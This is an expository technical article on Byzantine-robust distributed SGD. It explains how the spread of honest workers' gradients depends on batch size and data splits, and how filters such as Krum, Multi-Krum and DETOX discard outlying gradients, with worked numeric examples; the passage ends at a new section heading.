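# Honest gradient concentration and distance-based outlier filtering in Byzantine-robust distributed SGD

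## What is Byzantine-robust distributed SGD, and why compare gradients by distance?

Byzantine-robust distributed SGD is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong results. SGD, short for stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to fit such a model. It uses a small random batch of examples to compute the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, then takes a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats. In the distributed version, many machines (the workers) each compute a gradient on their own examples, and a central machine (the server) combines the gradients and takes the step. The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. In distributed computing, it now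 describes a component that may do anything.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that a single Byzantine worker can make ordinary distributed training fail. They proposed Krum, in which the server compares the workers' gradients by their distance from one another. Krum and related methods are distance-based filters, meaning that the server discards gradients that lie far from the others and uses the rest.

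### One training step

Write $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters at step $t$, a long list of numbers treated as a vector. The server sends $\theta_t$ to all $n$ workers. Worker $i$ draws $b$ examples from its data (the batch size), computes the gradient of the loss $\ell$ on each, and averages:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b} \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z_{i,k}).$$

Each worker sends its $v_i$ to the server. The server applies an aggregation rule $F$, a function that turns the $n$ received vectors into one, and updates the model with a step size $\gamma_t$:

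$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma_t\, F(v_1,\dots,v_n).$$

In ordinary training $F$ is the plain average. When the data are iid, every worker's examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Each $v_i$ is then an unbiased estimate of the true gradient $g$, the gradient of the loss over that distribution, and the average of $n$ such vectors is as accurate as one gradient computed on $nb$ examples. That accuracy is much of the reason for using more machines. When the data are non-iid, the distributions differ between workers, and each honest vector scatters around its own worker's expected gradient instead of around $g$. Blanchard and colleagues assume iid data. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call that assumption impractical in a distributed setting, since each worker holds only a small part of the data.

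### What a Byzantine worker may do

Up to $f$ of the $n$ workers, a fraction $\alpha = f/n$, are Byzantine and may send any vector. The rest are honest and follow the procedure above.

A worker can be Byzantine without being malicious. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, also lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biases in local datasets as causes. In the terms used here, a worker that computes faithfully on unusual data is an honest worker with non-iid data, but the server receives only a vector and cannot tell which case it has. In *Defenses against Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Deep Neural Networks*, Xia, Tao and Li (2020) treat hardware faults that flip bits in memory as too rare to matter much, at around one in several months, and let the server ignore a worker that misses a deadline. The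 main causes that remain are machines under an attacker's control and dishonest users who take part in training from their own devices.

Researchers nonetheless analyse the worst case. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and the vectors that the other workers are sending, and they can coordinate. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) also grants attackers full knowledge and collusion, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes them as omniscient. This assumption is useful because a guarantee against an omniscient attacker also covers every weaker attacker and every accident. Xia and colleagues defend it on weaker grounds. They say that without such knowledge the attackers' vectors would look totally different from honest ones, so any outlier removal would catch them.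 This seems overstated, because an attacker who controls a worker with ordinary training data can compute honest gradients on that data and estimate where the others lie.

The server is trustworthy in all of this work, but in the set-up of *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) it has no access to training data and does not know which workers are Byzantine. Training runs in synchronous rounds, so the server can tell when a worker has not sent a vector. Blanchard and colleagues count a missing vector as zero, whereas Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, have the server expel the worker, since only a faulty one would fail to respond.

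The goal also has to change, because nobody can minimise the loss over all workers' data when some of that data may be fictitious. Allouah and colleagues instead ask for a model at which the gradient of the honest workers' average loss is close to zero. Within a single step, the problem becomes estimating the average of the honest vectors without knowing which ones are honest, which *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) treats as robust mean estimation.

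### One worker controls any average

The plain average fails at this completely, and so does every weighted average. Let $F = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$ with non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, and suppose that worker $n$ is Byzantine and wants the server to output some vector $U$. It sends

$$v_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i v_i\Big),$$

and substituting this into $F$ cancels every honest term and leaves exactly $U$. This is the first lemma of Blanchard and colleagues. The server could protect itself by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero, but for that it would have to know that worker $n$ is the Byzantine one.

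For example, five workers are training a model with two parameters. Four honest workers send the gradients (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.9, 2.1) and (1.1, 1.9), which add up to (4.2, 7.8). To make the model worse at each step, an attacker controlling the fifth worker aims for a plain average of (−1, −2), roughly the reverse of the honest direction. The attacker sends 5 · (−1, −2) − (4.2, 7.8) = (−9.2, −17.8).

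The attack succeeds, but the malicious vector is about nine times as long as any honest one. If $h$ is the average of the honest vectors, a lone attacker who wants to move the overall average from $h$ to $U$ must send a vector $n$ times as far from $h$ as $U$ is. When $f$ attackers all send the same vector, the factor falls to $n/f$, or $1/\alpha$. Moving the average a long way therefore requires a vector that stands out, and a server that checked for such vectors would have caught this one.

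Comparing the $n$ vectors with one another is less direct than checking the workers' arithmetic, but it takes less computation. Blanchard and colleagues consider making all workers process the same examples, so that their answers must agree, but reject the idea because it loses the benefit of dividing the work. Xia and colleagues consider a server that recomputes some gradients itself. If the checks follow a fixed schedule, a worker that has access to the schedule can send its real gradient whenever a check is due and attack at every other step. Random checks avoid this problem but require too much computation.

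### Why the honest workers must be a majority

Comparing gradients cannot show which workers are honest when half of them are Byzantine. Suppose $n = 2f$, and half the workers send a vector $u$ while the other half send $w$. Either half could be the honest one. The server receives the same vectors in both cases, so a deterministic rule returns the same output in both, and in at least one case that output is at least $\|u - w\|/2$ from the honest average. The attackers can make the distance between $u$ and $w$ as large as they like.

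Liu and colleagues prove the point for whole training procedures. In their example, one of two workers is Byzantine and behaves exactly like an honest worker whose loss has its minimum slightly more than $2\epsilon$ away from the other's. No single answer lies within $\epsilon$ of both minima, so no deterministic algorithm can guarantee any accuracy $\epsilon$, however loose, once $f \geq n/2$. Choosing between the two minima at random would not restore the guarantee, because the server would still be wrong about half the time in one of the two cases. Bareilles and colleagues state the same limit for aggregation rules, that a rule's worst-case squared error can stay within a fixed multiple of the honest vectors' variance only if $n - 2f > 0$.

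If a majority of workers were honest and all honest workers sent the same vector, those $n-f$ identical vectors would outnumber the rest, and the server could output their common value. But honest gradients differ because each worker draws different examples, so the server cannot look for exact matches. The obvious substitute is to measure the distance between gradients.

### Why "closest to all the others" fails

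One natural rule is to pick the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. An honest vector is close to most of the others, so this rule should pick an honest one.

The rule works against a single attacker. Suppose the attacker's vector lies at distance $D$ from the honest average $h$, and the honest vector nearest to $h$ lies at distance $s$. The rule can select the attacker's vector only if $D \leq s\,n/(n-2)$. For large $n$ this bound is barely above $s$, so to be selected, the attacker's vector must be almost as close to $h$ as the nearest honest vector.

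Two attackers break it, as Blanchard and colleagues point out. The reason is an identity. Writing $\bar v$ for the plain average of all $n$ received vectors,

$$\sum_{j} \|u - v_j\|^2 = n\,\|u - \bar v\|^2 + \sum_j \|v_j - \bar v\|^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every candidate $u$, so the rule picks the received vector nearest to the plain average. One Byzantine worker can move that average anywhere. If there are two, the first can move the average far away and the second can send a vector equal to it, which the rule then selects.

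Suppose seven workers each send a single number. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends −65, which brings the average of those six numbers to −10. A second attacker, working with the first, sends −10, which leaves the average unchanged. The table gives each number's score under three rules, each of which selects the number with the lowest score.

| Vector | Squared distances to all others | Plain distances to all others | Squared distances to the three nearest |
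|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.8 to 1.2 | 4,447 to 4,508 | 77.5 to 78.4 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Byzantine, −10 | 3,630 | 110 | 356 |
| Byzantine, −65 | 24,805 | 385 | 11,697 |

Under the squared rule, the server picks −10, which has the wrong sign and is ten times the size of an honest gradient. This happens because squaring lets one very distant vector outweigh all the nearby ones. The introduction to the Krum preprint loosely describes the failing rule as a sum of distances, but the argument that follows requires squared distances. With plain distances, the server would not have picked −10 in this example.

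Blanchard and colleagues instead keep remote vectors out of the score. The exhaustive version of their approach examines every subset of $n-f$ vectors and keeps the most compact one. With 50 workers of whom 20 may be Byzantine, there are about 47 trillion such subsets, too many to examine routinely. Krum requires far less computation because the server scores each vector only by its distances to its near neighbours, as in the last column of the table. An honest worker always has at least $n-f-1$ honest companions, as *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) notes, so an honest worker's score never has to include a remote vector if it counts slightly fewer neighbours than that.

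### The two premises of distance filtering

Xia and colleagues explain the reasoning behind distance-based filters more openly than most. Their own filter, FABA, repeatedly removes the vector farthest from the current average. They rely on two observations, that most honest gradients do not differ much and that an attacker's gradient must lie far from the true one to do harm. They base the first on the central limit theorem. The average over a large enough batch of randomly assigned examples will, with high probability, be close to its expected value, and with iid data that value is the same for every worker. The arithmetic above gives the second some support, because moving the average a long way required a very distant vector.

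Both premises are vague about what counts as far. Blanchard and colleagues measure distance against the length of the true gradient, $\|g\|$. If the server's output is at a distance $r < \|g\|$ from $g$, it still has a positive component along $g$, and a small enough step still reduces the loss. To stall training, an attacker needs the server to output something like the zero vector, which is at distance $\|g\|$ from $g$, and to reverse training at full speed it needs $-g$, which is at distance $2\|g\|$.

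Whether a distance-based filter can detect $-g$ depends on the honest spread, the typical distance of honest workers' gradients from their own average in one step. Let $\|g\| = 1$, so $-g$ is at distance 2 from the true gradient. If the honest spread is 0.1, that distance is twenty spreads, and any sensible filter removes $-g$. If the honest spread is 5, the same vector is closer to the true gradient than a typical honest vector is, so distance gives a filter no basis for keeping the honest vector over $-g$.

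The second premise is also weak because it concerns only one step, and training takes thousands. A push too small to notice in one step could still add up if the attackers repeat it in the same direction at every step. The sections below examine both premises, starting with what determines the spread of honest gradients.

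## How do batch size and the split of the data set the spread of honest gradients?

When workers draw independent examples from the same distribution, the honest spread depends almost entirely on two quantities. One is the batch size $b$. The other is the sampling variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance between the gradient on a single example and the true gradient $g$, summed over all coordinates. (Blanchard and colleagues use $\sigma^2$ for one coordinate's share, so in a model with $d$ parameters their $d\sigma^2$ is the $\sigma^2$ used here.)

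### The variance of a batch gradient

Write $\xi_k$ for the error of example $k$, the difference between its gradient and $g$. A worker's error $v_i - g$ is the average of $b$ such errors, and its squared length is

$$\|v_i - g\|^2 = \frac{1}{b^2}\Big(\sum_{k} \|\xi_k\|^2 + \sum_{k \neq l} \xi_k \cdot \xi_l\Big).$$

Each of the $b$ terms in the first sum is $\sigma^2$ on average. The terms in the second sum are zero on average, because independent errors with mean zero have an expected dot product of zero. Hence

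$$\mathbb{E}\|v_i - g\|^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{b},$$

and an honest gradient typically lies at a distance $\sigma/\sqrt b$ from $g$, where "typically" means the root of the average squared distance. Two honest workers have independent errors, so their squared errors add, and the typical distance between them is $\sqrt2\,\sigma/\sqrt b$. The honest spread, measured from the average of the $m = n-f$ honest vectors, is $\sqrt{1-1/m}$ times $\sigma/\sqrt b$. With eight honest workers that is about 6% less than the distance from $g$.

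If $\sigma^2 = 100$ and the true gradient $g$ has length 1, then with $b = 25$ an honest gradient is typically at distance 2 from $g$ and 2.83 from another honest gradient. With $b = 400$, these distances are 0.5 and 0.71. Distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a spread of 0.1, at which the reversed gradient $-g$ was easy to detect, requires 10,000 examples per worker per step.

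The number of workers does not appear in $\sigma/\sqrt b$, so adding workers at a fixed batch size brings no individual vector closer to $g$, although it makes the average of their vectors more accurate. If the total number of examples per step is fixed instead, adding workers widens the spread. Eight workers that share 3,200 examples have batches of 400 and a typical distance of 0.5, whereas 128 workers sharing the same total have batches of 25 and a typical distance of 2. Xia and colleagues, who proposed the filter FABA, recommend distributed training partly because it divides a large batch into small portions that fit in each machine's memory, but their argument that honest gradients agree requires each portion to be large.

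### From a typical distance to a bound on every worker

In appealing to the central limit theorem, Xia and colleagues run together three mathematical results.

The variance formula gives the average squared distance from $g$. It is exact for every $b$ and needs only independent examples and a finite variance. The central limit theorem describes the shape of the distribution. If $d$ stays fixed while $b$ grows, the distribution of $\sqrt b\,(v_i - g)$ approaches a normal distribution. The $1/\sqrt b$ scale already follows from the variance formula, and the theorem gives no error estimate at a particular $b$. Its assumption of a fixed $d$ and growing $b$ also differs from practice, where a neural network may have millions of parameters and a batch of a few hundred examples. A concentration inequality gives an explicit bound on the probability that a vector lies farther than a chosen distance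 from $g$. Of these results, only a concentration inequality covers all workers at once. A server that filters by distance needs this because one stray honest gradient may lie farther out than an attacker's. FABA's analysis assumes that every honest gradient lies within some distance $\epsilon$ of the honest average.

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) uses a concentration inequality that Pinelis proved in 1994. Let $X_1,\dots,X_T$ be random vectors, each with mean zero given the earlier ones and each of length at most $M$. Then

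$$\Pr\big[\,\|X_1+\dots+X_T\|^2 > 2\log(2/\delta)\,M^2\,T\,\big] \le \delta .$$

To apply this to one worker, let the $X$'s be the errors $\xi_k$ of its $b$ examples and divide the sum by $b$. Giving each of the $m$ honest workers a failure probability of $\delta = p/m$ then yields, with probability at least $1-p$,

$$\max_{i\ \text{honest}} \|v_i - g\| \le M\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2m/p)}{b}} .$$

The bound depends on the number of workers only through a logarithm and does not depend on the number of parameters. It assumes that every example's gradient always lies within $M$ of $g$, which is stronger than limiting the distance on average.

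Other inequalities need different assumptions. Bernstein's inequality for vectors, which *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Newton* (2022) states with explicit constants, also uses the variance, and so gives a smaller radius when most examples lie well inside the limit $M$. *Sub-sampled Cubic Regularization for Non-convex Optimization* (2017) uses an inequality of this type to bound the distance between a batch gradient and the full gradient on a single machine. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *A Short Note on Concentration Inequalities for Random Vectors with SubGaussian Norm*, replace the hard limit with the assumption that the probability of an error longer than $t$ is at most $2e^{-t^2/2s^2}$ for some scale $s$. Their bound has an unspecified constant and a factor $\sqrt{\log(2d/\delta)}$, so it grows slowly with the number of parameters $d$. They leave open whether this dependence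 on $d$ is necessary.

The table shows the radius that contains all honest workers with 99% probability, for $b=400$, $\sigma=10$ and $M=20$. The first column of bounds uses only the variance, through Markov's inequality.

| Honest workers | Variance only | Pinelis | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 158 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 workers multiplies the variance-only radius by ten and the Pinelis radius by less than 1.3. Workers draw new gradients at every step, so a guarantee for a whole training run has to cover every worker at every step. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) does this with a factor of $\log(16mT/p)$ for $m$ workers and $T$ steps. In the example, covering 100,000 steps with ten workers raises the Pinelis radius from 3.9 to 6.2.

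All of these radii are several times the typical distance of 0.5, and all exceed 2, the distance from $g$ to $-g$. They cover the worst case among all distributions that meet the assumptions, and a much smaller radius would suffice for most of them. A proof that relies on such a bound may therefore require a much larger batch than training needs.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Gradient noise is heavy-tailed when a few examples have errors far larger than the rest. The variance formula still holds for such noise if the variance is finite, but the typical distance can be a poor estimate of any actual worker's distance.

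Suppose one example in 10,000 has a gradient at distance 1,000 from $g$, and all the others have nearly identical gradients. The rare examples alone give $\sigma^2 \approx 100$, the same variance as before. With $b=25$, the formula again gives a typical distance of 2, but no worker is at that distance. In a given step, about 99.75% of honest workers draw no rare example and lie about 0.1 from $g$, while the remaining 0.25% draw one and lie about 40 away. Among 400 honest workers, on average one per step looks like an extreme outlier, and a distance-based filter would discard its gradient.

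The error bound for a batch average weakens accordingly. *Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates in Polynomial Time* (2018) points out that when only the mean and covariance are finite, the radius needed for a given confidence is large compared with that for a normal distribution. The guarantee moves towards the table's variance-only column, where the radius grows with $\sqrt m$ instead of $\sqrt{\log m}$. A finite data set always has some largest error $M$, but a bound that uses $M$ helps little if $M$ is 1,000.

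This weakness comes from using the plain average. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019), a survey, describes other estimators that achieve the logarithmic dependence for every distribution with finite variance. Honest workers could in principle apply one of them to their own batches before sending their gradients, but this would take extra computation and introduce some bias. If the variance is infinite, $\sigma^2/b$ has no meaning, and the spread generally shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt b$.

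### Why honest gradients form a shell around g

When the number of parameters $d$ is large and the coordinates vary more or less independently, most honest gradients lie at nearly the same distance from $g$ and few lie close to it, whereas with one parameter they are most concentrated near $g$. The squared distance is a sum of $d$ squared coordinate errors. Some are above their average and others below, so the sum hardly changes from one worker to the next. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) gives the standard example, in which vectors with $d$ independent standard normal coordinates almost all lie close to distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin.

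If the noise is normal and equally large in every coordinate, the squared distance from $g$ has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 1.4% for $d=10{,}000$ parameters. At $b=25$ in the running example, nearly every honest gradient then lies between 1.95 and 2.05 from $g$. Practically none lies within distance 1, even though the probability density is highest at $g$, because a ball of radius 1 has only $2^{-d}$ times the volume of a ball of radius 2.

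This also explains why the bounds in the table were pessimistic. With 10,000 parameters, equal normal noise and $b = 400$, a standard bound for normal vectors places the gradients of all 1,000 honest workers within about 0.52 of $g$ with 99% probability, while Bernstein's inequality gave a distance of 3.0.

Honest gradients on the shell are also far from one another. Two independent errors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the distance between two honest gradients is close to $\sqrt2$ times the radius. A vector at the centre of the shell is therefore nearer to every honest gradient than the honest gradients are to each other, although no honest gradient is there. A malicious vector at distance $x$ from $g$, in a direction unrelated to the honest errors, lies about $\sqrt{x^2+\sigma^2/b}$ from each honest gradient. The reversed gradient has $x = 2$, so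 at $b = 25$ it is about 2.83 from each honest gradient. This is also the typical distance between two honest gradients, so pairwise distances cannot distinguish it from an honest gradient. At $b = 400$ the reversed gradient is about 2.06 from each honest gradient, while honest gradients are about 0.71 from each other, so it stands out clearly.

The shell is thin only if the noise spreads over many directions. If nearly all of it lies in 20 directions, 20 replaces $d$ in $\sqrt{2/d}$ and squared distances vary by about 30%, however many parameters the model has. Heavy-tailed noise can prevent a shell from forming, as in the example with distances of 0.1 and 40.

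### A random split leaves a lasting offset

So far every worker has drawn from the same distribution at every step. In practice, an operator often shuffles a data set once, divides it among the workers and keeps that split fixed. Honest workers' gradients then also differ because each worker's share is itself a random sample.

Let the data set have $N$ examples, let $g$ now be the gradient averaged over all of them, and let worker $i$ receive $N_i$ at random. Even if the worker used its whole share at every step, its gradient $g_i$ would differ from $g$. The variance of an average of $b$ examples drawn without replacement from $n_r$ is $\frac{n_r-b}{b(n_r-1)}\sigma^2$, as Data and Diggavi note for batches drawn from a worker's own data. The same formula applies one level up, with the worker's share as the sample and the full data set as the population:

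$$\mathbb{E}\|g_i-g\|^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{N_i}\cdot\frac{N-N_i}{N-1} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N_i}\Big(1-\frac{N_i}{N}\Big).$$

With 8 workers, $N_i = 5{,}000$ and $\sigma^2 = 100$, this is 0.0175, and the offset is about 0.13. No batch size removes the offset, and two workers that each used all 5,000 of their examples would still be about 0.2 apart. The formula assumes a model chosen independently of the split, so it is an approximation once the shares have influenced training. High-probability versions also exist. *Versatile Single-Loop Method for Gradient Estimator* (2022) proves Bernstein's inequality for vectors drawn without replacement and reports finding no rigorous proof elsewhere.

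The split does not widen the spread in a single step. A random batch from a random share is a random batch from the whole data set, so its expected squared distance from $g$ is still close to $\sigma^2/b$. With the split, however, part of this distance recurs at every step. This recurring part makes up 0.4% of the squared distance at $b=25$, 7% at $b=400$, and half at about $b=2{,}700$.

A small fixed offset in a worker's gradients can still matter over many steps. If a worker with batches of 400 averaged its gradients over 100 steps at nearly the same model, independent sampling noise would fall from about 0.5 to 0.05, while the offset would remain at 0.13. This affects any defence that accumulates gradients over time, including those based on momentum. For example, *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* compares running sums of workers' gradients and proves that, if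 the errors have mean zero at every step, the honest sums deviate from their expected path by an amount proportional to $\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps, up to a logarithm. A fixed offset adds up in proportion to $t$, so it eventually exceeds any allowance proportional to $\sqrt t$.

The offset also grows relative to sampling noise when workers take several steps on their own data before reporting, as in the setting of *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020). If we ignore changes in the gradient between steps, then over ten local steps with batches of 400, sampling noise adds up to about 1.5 and the offset to about 1.3, in units of the step size.

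### Fresh, reshuffled and sorted data

How examples reach the workers determines whether there is an offset and how long it lasts. With fresh sampling, which Blanchard and colleagues analyse, every worker draws each batch from the full data set and has no offset, but every worker needs access to all the data. As a compromise, the operator can reshuffle the data, redistributing the examples at random after each epoch (one pass through the data). Each offset is as large as under a fixed split, but workers get a new one every epoch, so a worker's average offset over ten epochs is about 0.04 instead of 0.13. Reshuffling requires moving the data every epoch, so it can't be used when the examples must stay on users' devices.

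Workers' average gradients differ much more when the data are sorted by class than when they are split at random. Suppose the data set has eight equally large classes and the operator skips the shuffle, so each worker gets one class. Suppose also that differences between the classes' average gradients account for just 1% of $\sigma^2$, or 1 out of 100. These differences would largely cancel within each worker's share under a random split, but they don't cancel under the sorted split, so each worker has a typical offset of 1, as large as the true gradient itself.

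| How workers get examples | Typical offset from $g$ | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws from all 40,000 | 0 | – |
| Random split, reshuffled | 0.13 | One epoch |
| Random split, fixed | 0.13 | All of training |
| Sorted by class | 1 | All of training |

Giving each worker more examples shrinks the offset when the data are split randomly, but not when they are sorted. The argument of Xia and colleagues therefore depends on the data being "randomly selected" as much as on the batch being large.

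### A concentration result for most honest workers

Data and Diggavi combine batch noise and differences between workers in one result, without assuming a hard limit on the errors. They allow each worker an arbitrary data set, but assume that its sampling variance is at most $\sigma^2$ and that its expected gradient lies within a distance $G$ of the average of all workers' expected gradients. The gradient dissimilarity bound $G$ is zero if all workers can draw from the same data.

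With only a finite variance, a few honest gradients may be anywhere, as the heavy-tailed example showed. Data and Diggavi therefore bound the spread of most of them. Choose a small fraction $\rho$ of workers to give up on. With probability at least $1-\exp(-\rho^2(1-\alpha)n/16)$, there is a set of at least $(1-\alpha-\rho)n$ honest gradients whose variance around their own average, in any single direction, is at most

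$$\frac{24\,\sigma^2}{b\,\rho}\Big(1+\frac{d}{(1-\alpha-\rho)\,n}\Big) + 16\,G^2 .$$

The analysis bounds the variance in each direction because the filter looks for directions in which the received vectors vary too much, instead of measuring each vector's distance. The proof goes through the honest gradients one at a time and keeps each one that leaves the accumulated variance below a slowly increasing limit. Each gradient is kept with probability at least $1-\rho/2$, so with many workers nearly all of them are kept.

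As earlier in the argument, the bound has a sampling part that shrinks as $1/b$ and a part from the data that does not depend on batch size. With 10% of workers Byzantine and $\rho = 0.1$, a 99% guarantee for a single step requires about 8,200 workers, and the failure probability adds up over steps. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful for a cluster of a few dozen machines. Data and Diggavi have federated learning in mind, where tens of thousands or even millions of devices may take part.

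The term with $d$ is also larger than it needs to be, because the underlying lemma takes the variance in a single direction and Data and Diggavi insert $\sigma^2/b$, the variance summed over all $d$ directions. For a network with 11 million parameters and 100 workers, $d/n$ is above 100,000, which makes the required batches seem enormous. A cruder argument gives a better bound under the same assumption. By Markov's inequality, the squared distance between an honest gradient and its own expected value exceeds $2\sigma^2/(b\rho)$ with probability at most $\rho/2$. With enough workers, fewer than a fraction $\rho$ of the honest gradients are that far away. Among the others, the variance around their expected values is at most $2\sigma^2/(b\rho)$ in any direction, whatever the number of parameters.

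Data and Diggavi also estimate how large $G$ is when each worker's data are a random sample of $N_i$ examples from that worker's own distribution. Let $G_0$ be the largest distance between one worker's expected gradient under its distribution and the average over all workers' distributions. If the tails of the gradient noise fall off fast enough, then with high probability

$$G \le G_0 + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log(N_i d)}{N_i}}\right).$$

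For iid data, $G_0$ is zero and the remaining term is the random-split offset in another form. The sampling variance generally grows in proportion to $d$, so $\sigma/\sqrt{N_i}$ also grows like $\sqrt{d/N_i}$. The extra logarithm comes from covering every possible model at once, which is a way to handle the dependence of the model in training on the workers' shares of the data. The result holds at any sample size if the noise has tails as light as a normal distribution's. If the tails decay only exponentially, each worker needs more examples than the model has parameters, which is rarely the case for large neural networks.

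### Making honest answers agree exactly

The spread of honest gradients would vanish if all honest workers computed them on the same examples. Blanchard and colleagues rejected giving all workers the same examples, but *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) does this within small groups.

In DETOX, the server randomly assigns workers to groups of $r$, an odd number, and keeps these groups throughout training. At each step, all members of a group receive the same batch, so the honest members return identical vectors. The server takes a majority vote in each group and uses zero if no vector has a majority. It then averages or filters the $n/r$ vote results within larger groups and combines the outputs, using a robust rule such as Multi-Krum or a median at one of these two stages.

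A group returns a malicious vector only if attackers outnumber honest workers in it. Rajput and colleagues tested DETOX with 45 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, in groups of three. With random grouping, an average of 0.43 groups out of 15 have a Byzantine majority, so attackers make up 11% of the workers but control only about 3% of the votes on average. However, about 40% of random groupings put at least two attackers in the same group, which they then control throughout training. An attacker who could choose which five workers to take over after the server had formed the groups would control two groups. To prevent a Byzantine majority under every placement, each group would need at least $2f+1$ workers, which is 11 here.

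The theoretical guarantee is stronger for larger groups, because the expected number of malicious votes falls exponentially with $r$. If $r \ge 3 + 2\log_2 f$ and the Byzantine fraction is small enough (at most 1/80 in the proof), only a roughly constant number of malicious votes remain, however many workers there are. The theorem does not cover the experiment, which had three workers per group and 11% attackers.

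Every worker must compute $r$ times as many gradients to cover the same number of distinct examples per step. In the tests, each worker processed 96 examples instead of 32, so the 45 workers computed 4,320 gradients on 1,440 distinct examples. Faster aggregation at the server offsets some of this extra computation. Krum, Multi-Krum and a related filter, Bulyan, compare all pairs of vectors, which takes time proportional to $n^2 d$. If the workers need time $T$ to compute their gradients without redundancy, the total time is $O(T+n^2d)$ for these filters and $O(T\log f+nd)$ for DETOX with groups of logarithmic size. Rajput and colleagues measured up to a threefold speedup per step, because the server had been the bottleneck.

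The DETOX paper also reports large gains in accuracy against an attack that hides malicious vectors among the honest ones. For example, an 18-layer image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45% with Multi-Krum alone to 80% with DETOX and Multi-Krum. Part of this gain may come from averaging more examples rather than from voting. An honest vote averages 96 examples, so its typical distance from $g$ is $1/\sqrt3$ times that of a 32-example gradient. Multi-Krum alone would have had the same reduction if each worker had processed 96 examples of its own, and it would have had 45 vectors to compare instead of 15. Separating the two effects would require a test with equal computation.

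Voting also requires two things that distance-based filters do not. Honest machines must return exactly the same numbers, but different processors may round the same sum differently. The server must own the data and assign examples to machines, so this form of DETOX cannot protect training on data that stay with their owners.

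## How do distance-based filters choose which gradients to discard?

Unless honest workers return identical vectors, as they do within a DETOX group, the server must choose which of $n$ different vectors to discard. Distance-based filters differ mainly in what they measure each vector's distance from, such as its nearest neighbours or the mean of all received vectors.

Most of these filters can be illustrated with six workers that each send a single number. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.03. The sixth is Byzantine and sends −3, and the server knows that $f = 1$. The average of all six is 0.36, about a third of the honest average.

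### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who made war on the Byzantine empire. At each training step, the server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of received vectors.
2. For each vector $v_i$, it finds the $n-f-2$ other vectors nearest to $v_i$ and adds up their squared distances from $v_i$. The sum is the score of $v_i$.
3. It outputs the vector with the lowest score and discards the rest. If several vectors tie, it takes the one from the worker with the smallest identifier.

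With six workers and $f=1$, each score uses three neighbours.

| Vector | Its three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.8, 0.95, 1.0 | 46.0425 |
| 0.8 | 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.1525 |
| 0.95 | 1.0, 0.8, 1.1 | 0.0475 |
| 1.0 | 0.95, 1.1, 0.8 | 0.0525 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.95, 1.3 | 0.0725 |
| 1.3 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.95 | 0.2525 |

Krum outputs 0.95. The attacker has no influence on this result, but the server has also thrown away four honest numbers.

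An honest vector has at least $n-f-1$ honest companions, one more than the $n-f-2$ neighbours used to score it. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) describes this difference as a safety margin. At least one honest companion is always left outside the neighbourhood, so any Byzantine vector inside must be at least as close as that companion. Attackers therefore cannot inflate an honest vector's score beyond what distances between honest vectors allow.

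The margin is not strictly necessary for this. If the server counted $n-f-1$ neighbours and one of them were Byzantine, another honest gradient would still have to lie outside the neighbourhood. Bareilles and colleagues use this larger neighbourhood and describe their rule as equivalent to the original, but the two rules can select different gradients. In the example, counting four neighbours instead of three gives 1.0 the lowest score (0.1425) and puts 0.95 third (0.17).

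The smaller neighbourhood also requires more workers. Blanchard and colleagues require at least $2f+3$. With only five workers, two of them Byzantine, each score uses a single neighbour. If the two attackers send the same vector, both score zero, and Krum selects that vector however far it is from the honest gradients.

Multi-Krum computes the same scores but averages the $m$ vectors with the lowest ones. Setting $m=1$ gives Krum, and $m=n$ gives the plain average. With $m=5$, the server drops only −3 from the example and outputs 1.03, the honest average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues set $m = n-f-2$, which is three here, so their version averages 0.95, 1.0 and 1.1 to get about 1.02. Blanchard and colleagues suggested running Krum repeatedly to use more than one worker's vector, but these later definitions score the vectors only once. According to Bareilles and colleagues, practitioners clearly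 prefer Multi-Krum to Krum.

### Minimum-diameter averaging

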